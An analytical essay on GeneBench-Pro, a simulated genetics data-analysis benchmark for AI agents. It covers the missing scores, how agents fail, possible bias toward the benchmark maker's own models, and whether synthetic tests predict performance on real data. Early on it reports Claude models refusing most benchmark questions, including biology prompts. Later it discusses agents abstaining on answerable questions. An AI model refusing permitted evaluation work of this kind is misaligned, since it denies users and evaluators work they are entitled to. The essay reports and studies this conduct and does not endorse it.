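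That table has no score for any Claude or Gemini model. OpenAI left out Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 because they refused most of the questions, and it gives no figure or explanation for Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several other organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because safety filters refused some prompts, including ones about biology, or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Some testers also withheld private questions because Anthropic now keeps prompts for 30 days, which is a concern for a benchmark that depends on secrecy.

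No score on the full benchmark had appeared for Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 by early October. Opus 5.5 passed five of 12 runs in Zhang and Li's test on altered data, but that test covered only four public problems, so the result can't be compared with a score on all 129.

Independent results are missing too. OpenAI gave Artificial Analysis 50 problems for independent testing, but as of 24 November 2026, GeneBench-Pro was not in that company's list of tests, *AI Model Evaluations*, or in the tables of its published methodology.

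Independent scores will probably look low when they appear, because OpenAI deliberately favoured difficult problems for the 50-problem set. When Li and Ho ran the same 50 problems themselves, Sol passed 16.3% of them on average, compared with 28.7% on the full benchmark. A score of about 16% for Sol from Artificial Analysis would therefore confirm OpenAI's figures.

OpenAI predicted in June that models might saturate the benchmark before 2027 if they kept improving at the same rate. It made the forecast after GPT-5.6 Sol scored nearly 17 points higher than GPT-5.5. Astra, which came out about two months later, improved on Sol by only 4.8 points. If the best score rose another 5 points every two months, it would reach about 47% by the end of December. OpenAI doesn't define saturation, but in its Astra announcement it uses the word for scores of 98% and above.

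The forecast looks wrong on this evidence, though a single release can raise scores a lot. Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of research tasks done in a command-line terminal, compared with 22.4% for Sol. But Astra improved little on GeneBench-Pro or on LifeSciBench, another OpenAI biology benchmark, where it beat Sol by 0.4 points.

### Noticing a problem without acting on it

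Li and Ho's main finding about failures is that agents notice warning signs in the data but don't change their method when they should. The agents treat each sign as something to clean up locally, then continue with their original plan. In the salt example, such an agent would report that older people eat more salt, correct a few impossible ages, and then regress blood pressure on salt alone.

They base this on the explanations that models submitted with their answers, and print three pairs of excerpts in which GPT-5.6 Sol acted on a clue and GPT-5.5 did not. In one problem, the agent has to use measurements of six fragments (peptides) of a protein to estimate how a genetic variant changes the amount of the protein. Both models removed four faulty calibration runs and corrected for differences between plates. GPT-5.5 then averaged all six peptides. Sol first estimated the variant's effect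 on each peptide separately, found that two disagreed with the others, and averaged the remaining four.

A variant can alter a peptide so that the instrument misreads it, even if the amount of protein stays the same. In an invented example with six peptides, each copy of the variant raises the readings from four unaltered peptides by 0.2 and lowers those from two altered ones by 0.4. Averaging all six readings shows no effect, while averaging the four from unaltered peptides gives the correct effect of 0.2.

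In another problem, the agent had to choose a reference panel of genetic data and estimate how much different cell types contribute to a trait's heritability. GPT-5.5 chose the panel by comparing how common each variant was and kept 13,100 variants. Sol also removed variants with poor-quality data or extreme associations, which left 12,658. That is only 3% fewer, but a few extreme values can dominate a regression.

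### The drug-response problem

The third pair of excerpts concerns a drug that patients start at different times. The agent has to estimate how the drug affects the time until an event, and how that effect depends on the patient's genotype. The drug takes 90 days to work. The files also contain a biomarker that tracks each patient's condition over time.

GPT-5.5 used a Cox model, the standard regression for this kind of data. The hazard is the rate at which the event happens to people who haven't had it yet, and a Cox model describes it as a baseline rate multiplied by a factor for each variable. GPT-5.5 counted patients as treated from 90 days after their first dose, which handles the delay correctly. It adjusted for genotype, age, sex and how ill the patient was at the start.

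This leaves out why people start the drug later. If a worsening biomarker leads doctors to prescribe it, the biomarker is a confounder. If the drug then improves the biomarker, the biomarker is also one of the drug's effects. An ordinary regression will then give a biased estimate whether it includes the biomarker or leaves it out.

In an invented trial, a coin flip decides which 1,000 of 2,000 patients start a drug at the first visit. At the second visit, a biomarker is high in 200 of the patients who started the drug and in 600 of the 1,000 who didn't. Doctors then prescribe the drug to 500 of those 600, and to 100 of the 400 untreated patients with a low biomarker. That leaves 400 patients who never take it. Over the following year, the risk of relapse without the drug is 40% for patients with a high biomarker and 20% for those with a low one. The drug lowers either risk by 10 percentage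 points.

If everyone had started at the first visit, the overall risk would be 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%. If nobody had ever taken the drug, it would be 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 20% = 32%. The true benefit of early treatment is therefore 18 points. An analyst who compares the early starters with the patients who never took the drug could get three different answers:

| Treatment of the second biomarker reading | Risk with the drug | Risk without it | Estimated benefit |
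|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 14% | 25% | 11 points |
| Compares patients with the same reading | 30% (high) or 10% (low) | 40% (high) or 20% (low) | 10 points |
| Uses it to weight the patients | 14% | 32% | 18 points |

The first analysis underestimates the benefit because the untreated group is unusually healthy. Doctors gave the drug to most of the sicker patients, so only 100 of the 400 who never took it have a high biomarker. The second analysis removes this bias, but because it compares only patients with the same reading, it also leaves out the part of the drug's effect that comes from improving the reading.

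Weighting avoids both mistakes. A patient with a high biomarker had a one in six chance of staying untreated, so each of the 100 who did counts six times. A patient with a low biomarker had a three in four chance, so each of the 300 counts 4/3 times. The weighted group represents 600 patients with high readings and 400 with low ones, like the original 1,000. The analyst can then compare it with the early starters without holding the biomarker fixed.

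GPT-5.5 made essentially the first mistake, but used hazards instead of risks. Adding the biomarker to its model, the obvious repair, would have led to the second mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol used a marginal structural model, in this case a Cox model fitted to weighted patients. It calculated the weights from the current biomarker and the patients' characteristics at the start, and "stabilised" them, which means scaling them so that no patient counts for too much.

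Sol also excluded 818 patients flagged in the files as already taking the drug when the study began. Patients who relapsed or reacted badly soon after starting the drug might already have dropped out of this group, so including it could make the drug look better than it is.

Weighting only works if the agent has data on everything that influenced both the prescription and the outcome. In a real study Sol would have to assume this, but whoever builds a simulation can make it true.

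### How good is the evidence for the gap?

The excerpts clearly show that Sol chose better methods, but they are weaker evidence that GPT-5.5 had noticed the problems. In the drug example, the quoted part of GPT-5.5's explanation covers the timing of treatment but not the changing biomarker or the flagged patients. In the protein example, the quoted part doesn't mention the peptides with conflicting results. GPT-5.5 may have seen these clues and ignored them, or it may not have looked for them.

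Lex Flagel, one of the outside reviewers, had a different impression. He told OpenAI that most agents seemed to fail on discrepancies in the data, such as swapped ancestry labels, because "they aren't cautious enough about data issues", which sounds more like a failure to notice. Both failures probably occur, but Li and Ho chose their examples by hand and don't count how often each happens. Researchers could find out by telling agents about the warning sign in the prompt, which should hardly change their scores if they had already noticed it.

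Long analyses may also fail because small risks of error add up. The median problem has six decision points. An agent that got each one right 81% of the time, independently, would pass such a problem 28% of the time, close to Sol's score. GPT-5.5's score of 12% would correspond to 70% per decision, so under this assumption a modest improvement at each step can more than double the final score.

But independent errors can't explain all of Sol's failures. If Sol got each decision right 81% of the time, it would fail a six-decision problem ten times in a row about 4% of the time, and a 13-decision problem, the longest in the benchmark, about half the time. Yet Sol never passed 45.7% of the problems. On many of them, it must be making the same wrong choice every time, or the grader must be rejecting a sound one. Running the agent more times and taking the most common answer wouldn't help on those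 problems.

### OpenAI's models on OpenAI's test

OpenAI wrote the problems and ran the tests, and one of its models scored highest. It made the problems harder based on how its own models handled them, and reasonably expected this to put those models at a disadvantage. Suppose models A and B each solve half of 200 draft problems, independently of each other. If the author keeps only the 100 that A fails, A scores 0% and B scores about 50%. The bias is smaller if the two models tend to fail on the same problems, or if the author makes problems harder in ways that affect every model.

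Trial runs can also favour the model used in them. Suppose models A and B each analyse 60 of 100 problems soundly, but the grader wrongly rejects ten of each model's sound analyses because the prompt was ambiguous or the problem's author hadn't thought of the method. Both score 50%. The author then reads A's attempts and fixes the ten faults that affected A. If B's ten faults are in other problems, A now scores 60% and B still scores 50%. Li and Ho used trial runs to look for mismatches between prompt and grader. They also used AI systems to help design and review the problems. If these were GPT models, the intended solutions may resemble what a GPT model would naturally do.

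OpenAI also has advantages now that the benchmark is finished, because it can see all 129 problems and could use the scores to decide which training methods to keep, even if it never trains on the problems themselves. There is no evidence that it has done this, but outsiders can't check.

OpenAI responds to the suspected bias against its own models by saying that competing models at best matched the corresponding GPT model at release, and usually fell well short. Li and Ho's own results don't quite support this. Opus 4.8 scored 16.0%, while GPT-5.5, OpenAI's main model until late June, scored 12.0%. Before GPT-5.6, the only OpenAI models ahead of Opus were GPT-5.5 Pro, at 20.5%, and GPT-5.4 Pro, at 16.3%. Even if OpenAI's claim were accurate, it wouldn't settle the question, because a model could lead either despite a bias against it or because of a bias in its favour.

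The relative gaps between models depend on the choice of problems. On the 50 problems that went to Artificial Analysis, Sol scored 16.3%, more than three times Opus 4.8's 4.8%. On the other 79, their full-benchmark scores imply about 36.5% for Sol and 23.1% for Opus, or about 1.6 times as high. GPT-5.5 and Opus were almost level on the 50 problems, but Opus was well ahead on the rest.

OpenAI notes that its lead over open models such as GLM 5.2 is larger than coding benchmarks would suggest, and concludes that those models are more specialised for coding. This may be true, but a test that favoured GPT models would produce the same result.

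Outside runs on other benchmarks suggest that Sol's lead over Opus 4.8 is at least partly real. *How Good is Opus 5 at Biology?* (2026), from the biology software company LatchBio, compares models on several data-analysis tests. On long tasks in spatial biology, which studies where in a tissue genes are active, Sol scored 38.9% and Opus 4.8 scored 11.1%. The newer Claude Opus 5 scored 25.0% on those tasks, came within two points of Sol on short single-cell tasks, and beat Sol by 3.2 points on another benchmark. On Anthropic's BioMysteryBench, which Vals AI ran independently, the top five included models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, all within two points of each other. None of these results shows a GPT lead in biology as broad as the one on GeneBench-Pro, but the tests differ too much to show how much of that lead is due to bias.

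Anyone can rerun the ten public GeneBench-Pro problems, but ten are too few to rank agents reliably. Sol scored 24% on them and Opus 4.8 scored 18%, each with a margin of error above 20 points.

### No human score

GeneBench-Pro has no human pass rate to compare these figures with, whereas experts attempted every question in BioMysteryBench. The estimate of 20 to 40 expert hours per problem comes from a survey of reviewers who had seen the intended solutions, and nobody timed an expert on a problem. Alexander Strudwick Young, a geneticist at UCLA who reviewed some of the problems, thought that a graduate student would struggle with them without repeated feedback from an experienced supervisor.

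OpenAI uses the survey to compare costs. At $200 an hour, 20 to 40 hours of expert work cost $4,000 to $8,000, while an agent's attempt costs several dollars. The comparison leaves out the cost of checking the agent's answers. At Sol's June pass rate, an agent produces about five wrong answers for every two right ones, and real data has no answer key to separate them. A company that had to pay an expert to redo each analysis would save nothing. It would save a lot if the expert could review the agent's work in an hour or two, but OpenAI didn't ask in its survey how long a review would take.

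## Does a score on synthetic data predict work on real data?

A company that hires an AI analyst will give it real files, but a simulator contains only the complications its author thought of. In the salt example, patients whose doctors have warned them about high blood pressure might understate how much salt they eat. Recorded salt intake would then depend partly on blood pressure, and regressing blood pressure on salt and age would give the wrong answer. None of the four equations includes this effect, so an agent that never considered it would lose no points on the test. Outside reviewers can point out that a simulation looks unrealistic, but they too can only suggest complications they know about.

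Simulated problems also come with more helpful information than real ones. The cholesterol problem includes an audit file that shows how statins changed the laboratory readings. A real hospital may have no such file, or it may have twenty files, eighteen of them irrelevant. An agent's learned habit of asking what each file is for is therefore more useful on GeneBench-Pro than in a hospital.

### An old argument about simple tests

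Researchers who develop causal discovery algorithms have argued about this for years. In *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data*, Brouillard, Squires and colleagues (2025) criticize their field for testing its methods on toy datasets that don't resemble real data. The simulated data usually satisfy every assumption the algorithm makes, such as that no common cause is missing from the data. Many studies even generate the data with the same type of model that the algorithm fits.

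Brouillard and colleagues reviewed 167 papers from major machine learning conferences between 2019 and 2024. Only 20% relied on purely synthetic data alone, and 62% used some real data, so testing only on synthetic data is less common than their abstract suggests. The real data were limited, however. Four-fifths of the real datasets had 20 variables or fewer, and 35% of the papers that used real data had the same one as their only real dataset, the protein measurements from human cells on which Reisach and colleagues tried their sorting rule. Brouillard and colleagues note that the accepted causal graph for those proteins is not definitive, varies between studies, and often leaves out feedback loops. An algorithm's score on this dataset therefore partly depends on which version of the graph a paper used.

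Real data can provide a better test when scientists have intervened on the system. For example, if they blocked one protein and measured the others, an algorithm can predict those measurements without seeing them, and its predictions can then be compared with the real values. Yet 89% of the papers whose real data included interventions didn't test predictions this way.

Poinsot and colleagues accept most of these complaints but blame the way researchers use synthetic data. A typical study tests its method on a few hand-picked models, keeps settings such as the amount of confounding fixed, and never checks what happens when the method's assumptions fail. They want experiments that vary the models, the settings and whether the assumptions hold. Panayiotou and colleagues tried to make such experiments possible with a generator that samples causal models from a declared range, though they concede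 that synthetic tests can't replace real data.

Failure on a synthetic dataset is better evidence about how an agent will do on real data than success is. If an agent reads that high blood pressure causes protein in the urine and then adjusts for urinary protein anyway, there is little reason to trust it with real patients. An agent that passes has shown that it can handle the complications in that simulation. Researchers can test it on more by varying the simulation, for example by adding confounding or making a linear relationship curved, but they can include only complications they have thought of and know how to model.

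### How a simulated world picks the winner

A simulation can also favour one method over another without anyone intending it. Curth and van der Schaar (2021), in *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, found this in the most popular benchmark for methods that estimate how a treatment's effect differs between people. (CATE stands for conditional average treatment effect, the average effect among people with given characteristics.)

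The benchmark uses 747 infants from the Infant Health and Development Program, a randomised trial of an intervention for premature babies with low birth weight. Jennifer Hill, the statistician who built the benchmark, removed the treated infants with nonwhite mothers so that the treated and untreated groups would differ. The infants' 25 recorded characteristics are real, but Hill replaced the outcomes with simulated ones.

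On these data, a neural network called TARNet had beaten causal forests, a well-established statistical method, by a wide margin. TARNet predicts each infant's outcome with and without treatment, then subtracts one prediction from the other. A causal forest estimates the difference directly, which helps when the difference follows a simpler pattern than the two outcomes do.

In the benchmark, it doesn't. The untreated outcome grows exponentially with a weighted sum of the infant's characteristics, while the treated outcome follows a straight line. Curth and van der Schaar changed one equation by adding the untreated outcome to the treated one, so that the effect itself became a straight line. With *x* as the weighted sum and an invented constant of 5, the two versions look like this:

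| *x* | Untreated outcome | Treated, original | Effect, original | Treated, altered | Effect, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6 | 3.3 | 8.7 | 6 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7 | −0.4 | 14.4 | 7 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 8 | −12.1 | 28.1 | 8 |

The infants and their characteristics stayed the same, but the ranking reversed. Causal forests now did best throughout, and neural networks no longer had a clear advantage. Hill did not design the original equations to imitate real infants, so neither ranking is good evidence about which method a paediatrician should use.

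The way researchers averaged the results also mattered. The benchmark has 100 simulated versions, and the spread of the effect between infants ranges from 0.04 to 51.51 across them. Errors are far larger where the spread is large, so a few extreme versions dominate the average. The forests did better than the networks when the spread was small, even with the original equations.

An agent benchmark can favour an agent's habits in the same way. Most relationships in the cholesterol problem are linear, which suits an agent that uses linear regression by default. Another agent might default to a flexible machine learning model, which needs more data to recover a linear relationship, so its estimate could easily fall outside a narrow tolerance band. If LDL rose steeply with weight only above a certain BMI, the second agent might pass and the first fail. Using 129 problems from several areas of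 genetics offsets some of this bias, but not a bias that most of the problems share.

### Real patients with simulated outcomes

Hill's benchmark is semi-synthetic, meaning that it combines real measurements with simulated treatments or outcomes. The real measurements contain patterns that an author might not think to simulate, such as how a mother's age, income and smoking are related. The correct answers are known because the treatments or outcomes are simulated.

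The largest early test of this kind was a competition at the 2016 Atlantic Causal Inference Conference, run by Vincent Dorie and colleagues. The organisers took 58 characteristics of 4,802 people from the Collaborative Perinatal Project, a study of pregnancies and children. They then simulated who received a treatment and each person's outcome, generating 100 datasets under each of 77 settings, or 7,700 in total. The settings varied the strength of confounding, the shape of the outcome equations and how much the effect differed between people. Entrants had to estimate the treatment's average effect on the people who received it.

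*Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference* (2017) reports results from 30 competitors, some of whom submitted automatic methods while others analysed the data by hand. The competitors did not make the data, so they could not design it to suit their own methods. The most consistent finding was that methods did better if they modelled the outcome flexibly instead of assuming a straight line or other fixed shape.

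That advice is sensible if real outcomes are about as nonlinear as the simulated ones, but the organisers chose how nonlinear to make the simulations. When Curth and van der Schaar reran methods on three of the 77 settings, the same method's error often differed more between datasets from one setting than the errors of different estimation strategies differed on one dataset.

Hernán (2019), an epidemiologist, made a more basic objection in a comment on the competition. He argued that causal inference requires knowledge of the subject as well as statistical technique, and that the competition tested only the technique. He concluded that such competitions can advise practitioners only "under ideal conditions". In the salt example, ideal conditions would mean giving entrants a table without the protein column and telling them that the remaining columns were safe to adjust for. They could not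 then make the mistake that makes salt look harmless. In *Rejoinder*, Dorie, Hill and colleagues (2019) disputed some of the criticism they had received but described the competition's limitations as an opportunity for later competitions.

In the automatic version, each team also had to write one script that analysed all 7,700 datasets, according to *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026), which reuses the competition to test language models. This was possible because the datasets had a similar structure, but such a script can't check whether a particular column makes sense. The competition is attractive for testing current models because the entrants' code never became public, so a model is less likely to have seen the solutions. But a model that writes an excellent script has shown the skill that Hernán considered insufficient in 2019.

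The newer agent benchmarks are better on this point. In the carrier-screening problem, most of the work is deciding what the readings mean and which people they represent. But GeneBench-Pro lacks the real half of the data, because everything in it is simulated.

### Attempts to get closer to reality

Some researchers train a generative model on a real dataset to produce similar datasets that contain an effect the user chooses. Poinsot and colleagues tested a popular tool for this, RealCause, on a version of the infant data with a true average effect of 4.02. The tool's developers had reported an error of 0.17. Across 20 random seeds, Poinsot and colleagues found an average error of 0.38 and a maximum of 1.77. With one seed and 100 versions of the data, the average was 0.95 and the maximum was 9.45, more than twice the effect itself. The method that looked best under one seed could rank among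 the worst under another. *Improving Generative Methods for Causal Evaluation via Simulation-Based Inference* (Amaranath, Muralikrishnan and colleagues, 2026) still describes making synthetic data that accurately reflect real observations as a challenge.

Another approach keeps the real outcomes too. The researcher starts with a randomised trial, which gives a trustworthy average effect, and selectively deletes patient records until the remaining data look like those from a biased observational study.

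Suppose a trial has 1,000 young and 1,000 old patients, with half of each group on the drug. Among the young, 80% recover with the drug and 70% without it; among the old, 50% recover with it and 40% without it. The drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in both groups. A researcher then deletes 400 of the 500 young patients who took the drug and 400 of the 500 old patients who didn't. Of the 600 remaining patients on the drug, 330 recovered (55%), compared with 390 of the 600 without it (65%), so the drug seems to do harm. An agent that compares patients of the same age still finds the 10-point benefit, which matches the result of the full trial.

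The patients and their recoveries in this test are real, but the bias is artificial because the researcher created it by deleting patients by age, which is recorded in the file. Poinsot and colleagues note that the choice of which patients to delete can greatly affect the results. The test also needs a trial large enough that the researcher can delete many of its patients, and researchers turned to simulated data because large trials are scarce.

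### Comparing scores on real and synthetic questions

The evidence so far concerns only statistical methods. For language models, the most direct comparison comes from *CauSciBench*, a benchmark that Acharya, Zhang and colleagues presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026. Its more than 300 causal questions come from published studies, from textbook examples and well-known datasets, and from simulated scenarios for which a GPT model wrote the background story and column names. The model being tested has to choose a method and variables, estimate the effect and interpret it.

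The table shows how well GPT-5-mini chose the method, as an F1 score out of 100. Each row is a different way of prompting it.

| Prompting strategy | Published studies | Textbook | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 60.6 | 85.4 | 89.0 |
| Reason step by step first | 53.8 | 88.4 | 91.6 |
| Reason by writing a program | 49.6 | 71.8 | 80.9 |
| Alternate between reasoning and actions | 51.8 | 82.5 | 65.8 |
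| Average | 54.0 | 82.0 | 81.8 |

In *CauSciBench*, scores on synthetic data consistently overestimated performance on real data across all the models tested. GPT-5-mini, for example, scored about 28 points lower on the published studies than on the synthetic scenarios.

The synthetic scores did not reliably predict the ranking of the strategies either. The strategy of reasoning first came top on the synthetic scenarios but second on the published studies. Alternating between reasoning and actions, the closest of the four to how current agents work, came last on the synthetic scenarios by 15 points but was only 2 points behind reasoning first on the published studies. In four of the six possible pairs, the same strategy did better on both sources, and chance alone would give three on average. But these are four ways of prompting one old model, so the results give little evidence about whether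 a ranking of different models would carry over.

Acharya and colleagues attribute the lower scores on published studies to real files having more variables, more text that needs converting into numbers, and more complicated research designs. This is plausible, but the answer keys also differ. The right method for a simulated scenario follows from how the data were made, whereas the answer key for a published study is the method the original researchers used, so another sound method counts as a mistake.

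This could explain much of the gap. Suppose F1 is a simple pass rate and a model chooses a sound method 82% of the time on both kinds of data, but a third of its sound choices on real data differ from the paper's. It would then score about 55% on the published studies without being any worse at analysing them. A third is probably too high, since some research designs leave little choice of method, but the benchmark can't separate disagreement with the paper from error.

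The numerical keys have the same weakness. One question is about the effect of education on earnings, and its key comes from a 1993 paper by the economist David Card, who used growing up near a college as an instrument. He estimated that each extra year of education raises the logarithm of wages by 0.132, with a standard error of 0.049. The grader accepts answers within 5% of the key, which is 0.0066 in either direction, or about an eighth of a standard error. An analyst who made one different but reasonable choice of control variables could get an estimate outside that range and fail. If people who grew up near colleges earn more for other reasons that the control variables miss, the key is also too high.

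The labels do not always show whether the data are real or simulated. One question in the textbook group is about how home visits by doctors affect infants' cognitive scores. Its data file is called "ihdp.csv" and its answer is 4.0. The name and the number match Hill's semi-synthetic benchmark, whose equations always set the average effect on the treated infants to 4. A model that answers correctly has recovered a simulated effect, although the question appears to be about real children.

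A model may have read the published studies during training, which should help it on them, so the low scores there are more striking. But the models are old, and some of their failures had little to do with causal judgement. For example, under two of the four strategies, OpenAI's o3 produced code that ran to completion less than half the time.

A low score for choosing the expected method also doesn't imply a bad estimate. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent*, gave an agent tools for estimating causal effects, then added step-by-step guidance from an established workflow. On the same questions, the guidance improved the agent's score for choosing the expected method by 19.6 points on a normalised scale, but worsened its score for numerical accuracy by 10.3. Whether synthetic results carry over to real data may therefore depend on whether a benchmark grades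 the choice of method or numerical accuracy.

Causal discovery algorithms succeeded on simulated data partly because variances rose from cause to effect, a pattern that real data may lack. CausalArena, a leaderboard with 18 methods, now has separate tracks for synthetic and real data, which makes it easier to see when a method does well on only one.

One could test this directly by giving the same agents both synthetic and real-data tests and comparing their rankings. The real-data test could use questions like those in BioMysteryBench, whose answer keys are measured facts rather than someone's analysis. The experiment would need more agents than one might expect, because with only eight, the rank correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The agents should also be about equally advanced. Newer models tend to do better at everything, so a mix of old and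 new ones would produce a high correlation even if the synthetic test were useless for choosing among the best current models.

### What if every problem hides a flaw?

Every GeneBench-Pro problem has at least three decision points, while a real dataset may have none. If an agent always assumes something is wrong with the data, that assumption will hold for every benchmark problem, but on real data the agent will sometimes correct a problem that doesn't exist.

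In an invented example, a suspicious agent gets the right answer on 80% of flawed datasets but only 70% of clean ones, because it makes harmful corrections to the rest. A more trusting agent gets 60% of the flawed datasets right and 95% of the clean ones. The suspicious agent scores 20 points higher on a benchmark made only of flawed datasets. But if 30% of a company's datasets are flawed, the trusting agent gets 84.5% of them all right and the suspicious one gets 73%. The suspicious agent does better only if more than about 56% of the datasets are flawed.

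The harm done by correcting for a flaw that isn't there depends on the correction. If clinic attendees came at random, reweighting them only adds a little noise. Deleting data that look wrong is more dangerous. In the GeneBench-Pro problem about protein fragments, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly dropped two of six fragments because they disagreed with the other four. In a clean version of that problem, a genetic variant might raise all six readings by 0.2, with each estimate having random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. An agent that drops the two lowest would then report an effect of about 0.25 on average, a quarter too high.

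It is hard to say how common flawed datasets are in practice. Most real data have something wrong with them, which is a reason for suspicion. But many of these faults barely affect the conclusion, whereas every fault that counts as a decision point in GeneBench-Pro does affect it. The agent's task there is to find and correct the faults, while in real work it also has to judge which ones are worth correcting.

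Too little suspicion currently seems to be a bigger problem than too much, judging by the failures Li and Ho describe. That could change if companies train agents on many problems of this type, because the training would reward finding a flaw and never penalize inventing one.

In CausalDS, Leban and colleagues penalise one kind of excessive suspicion by failing agents that abstain on answerable questions, as several did on the front-door problems. The test doesn't isolate another kind, where an agent "repairs" good data and reports a confident number.

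GeneBench-Pro can't measure the harm done by needless repairs either, because it has no clean problems. The benchmark could add a matched version of each problem, simulated with the same prompt, files and column names but without the flaws. In the clean version of the cholesterol problem, people would attend the clinic regardless of their LDL, and the laboratory readings would come from before anyone started taking statins. The audit file would still be there and would show that no correction was needed.

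Removing flaws takes some care. The author couldn't simply undo the damage to columns 18 and 19, because they would then be identical to variant 42 and three answers would be correct. They would have to contain unrelated variants instead. The tolerance band would also need to accept harmless corrections such as unnecessary reweighting. Each agent would then produce one of four results on a pair:

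| Flawed version | Clean version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | The agent checks whether a correction is needed |
| pass | fail | The agent corrects the data either way |
| fail | pass | The agent runs the obvious analysis either way |
| fail | fail | The agent has some other difficulty with the problem |

An author could also make extra versions of a problem, each with one flaw removed. A problem with six decision points would need six extra versions. If an agent failed only when a particular flaw was missing, that would show that it corrects for that flaw without checking whether it is present.

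The same experiment would work with real data. A researcher could take a dataset with a known answer, such as which gene the experimenters disabled, and swap the labels of a few samples in one copy. An agent should report the swapped labels in the altered copy and report no swaps in the original. Both copies would contain real biological data, and only the label swaps would be artificial.
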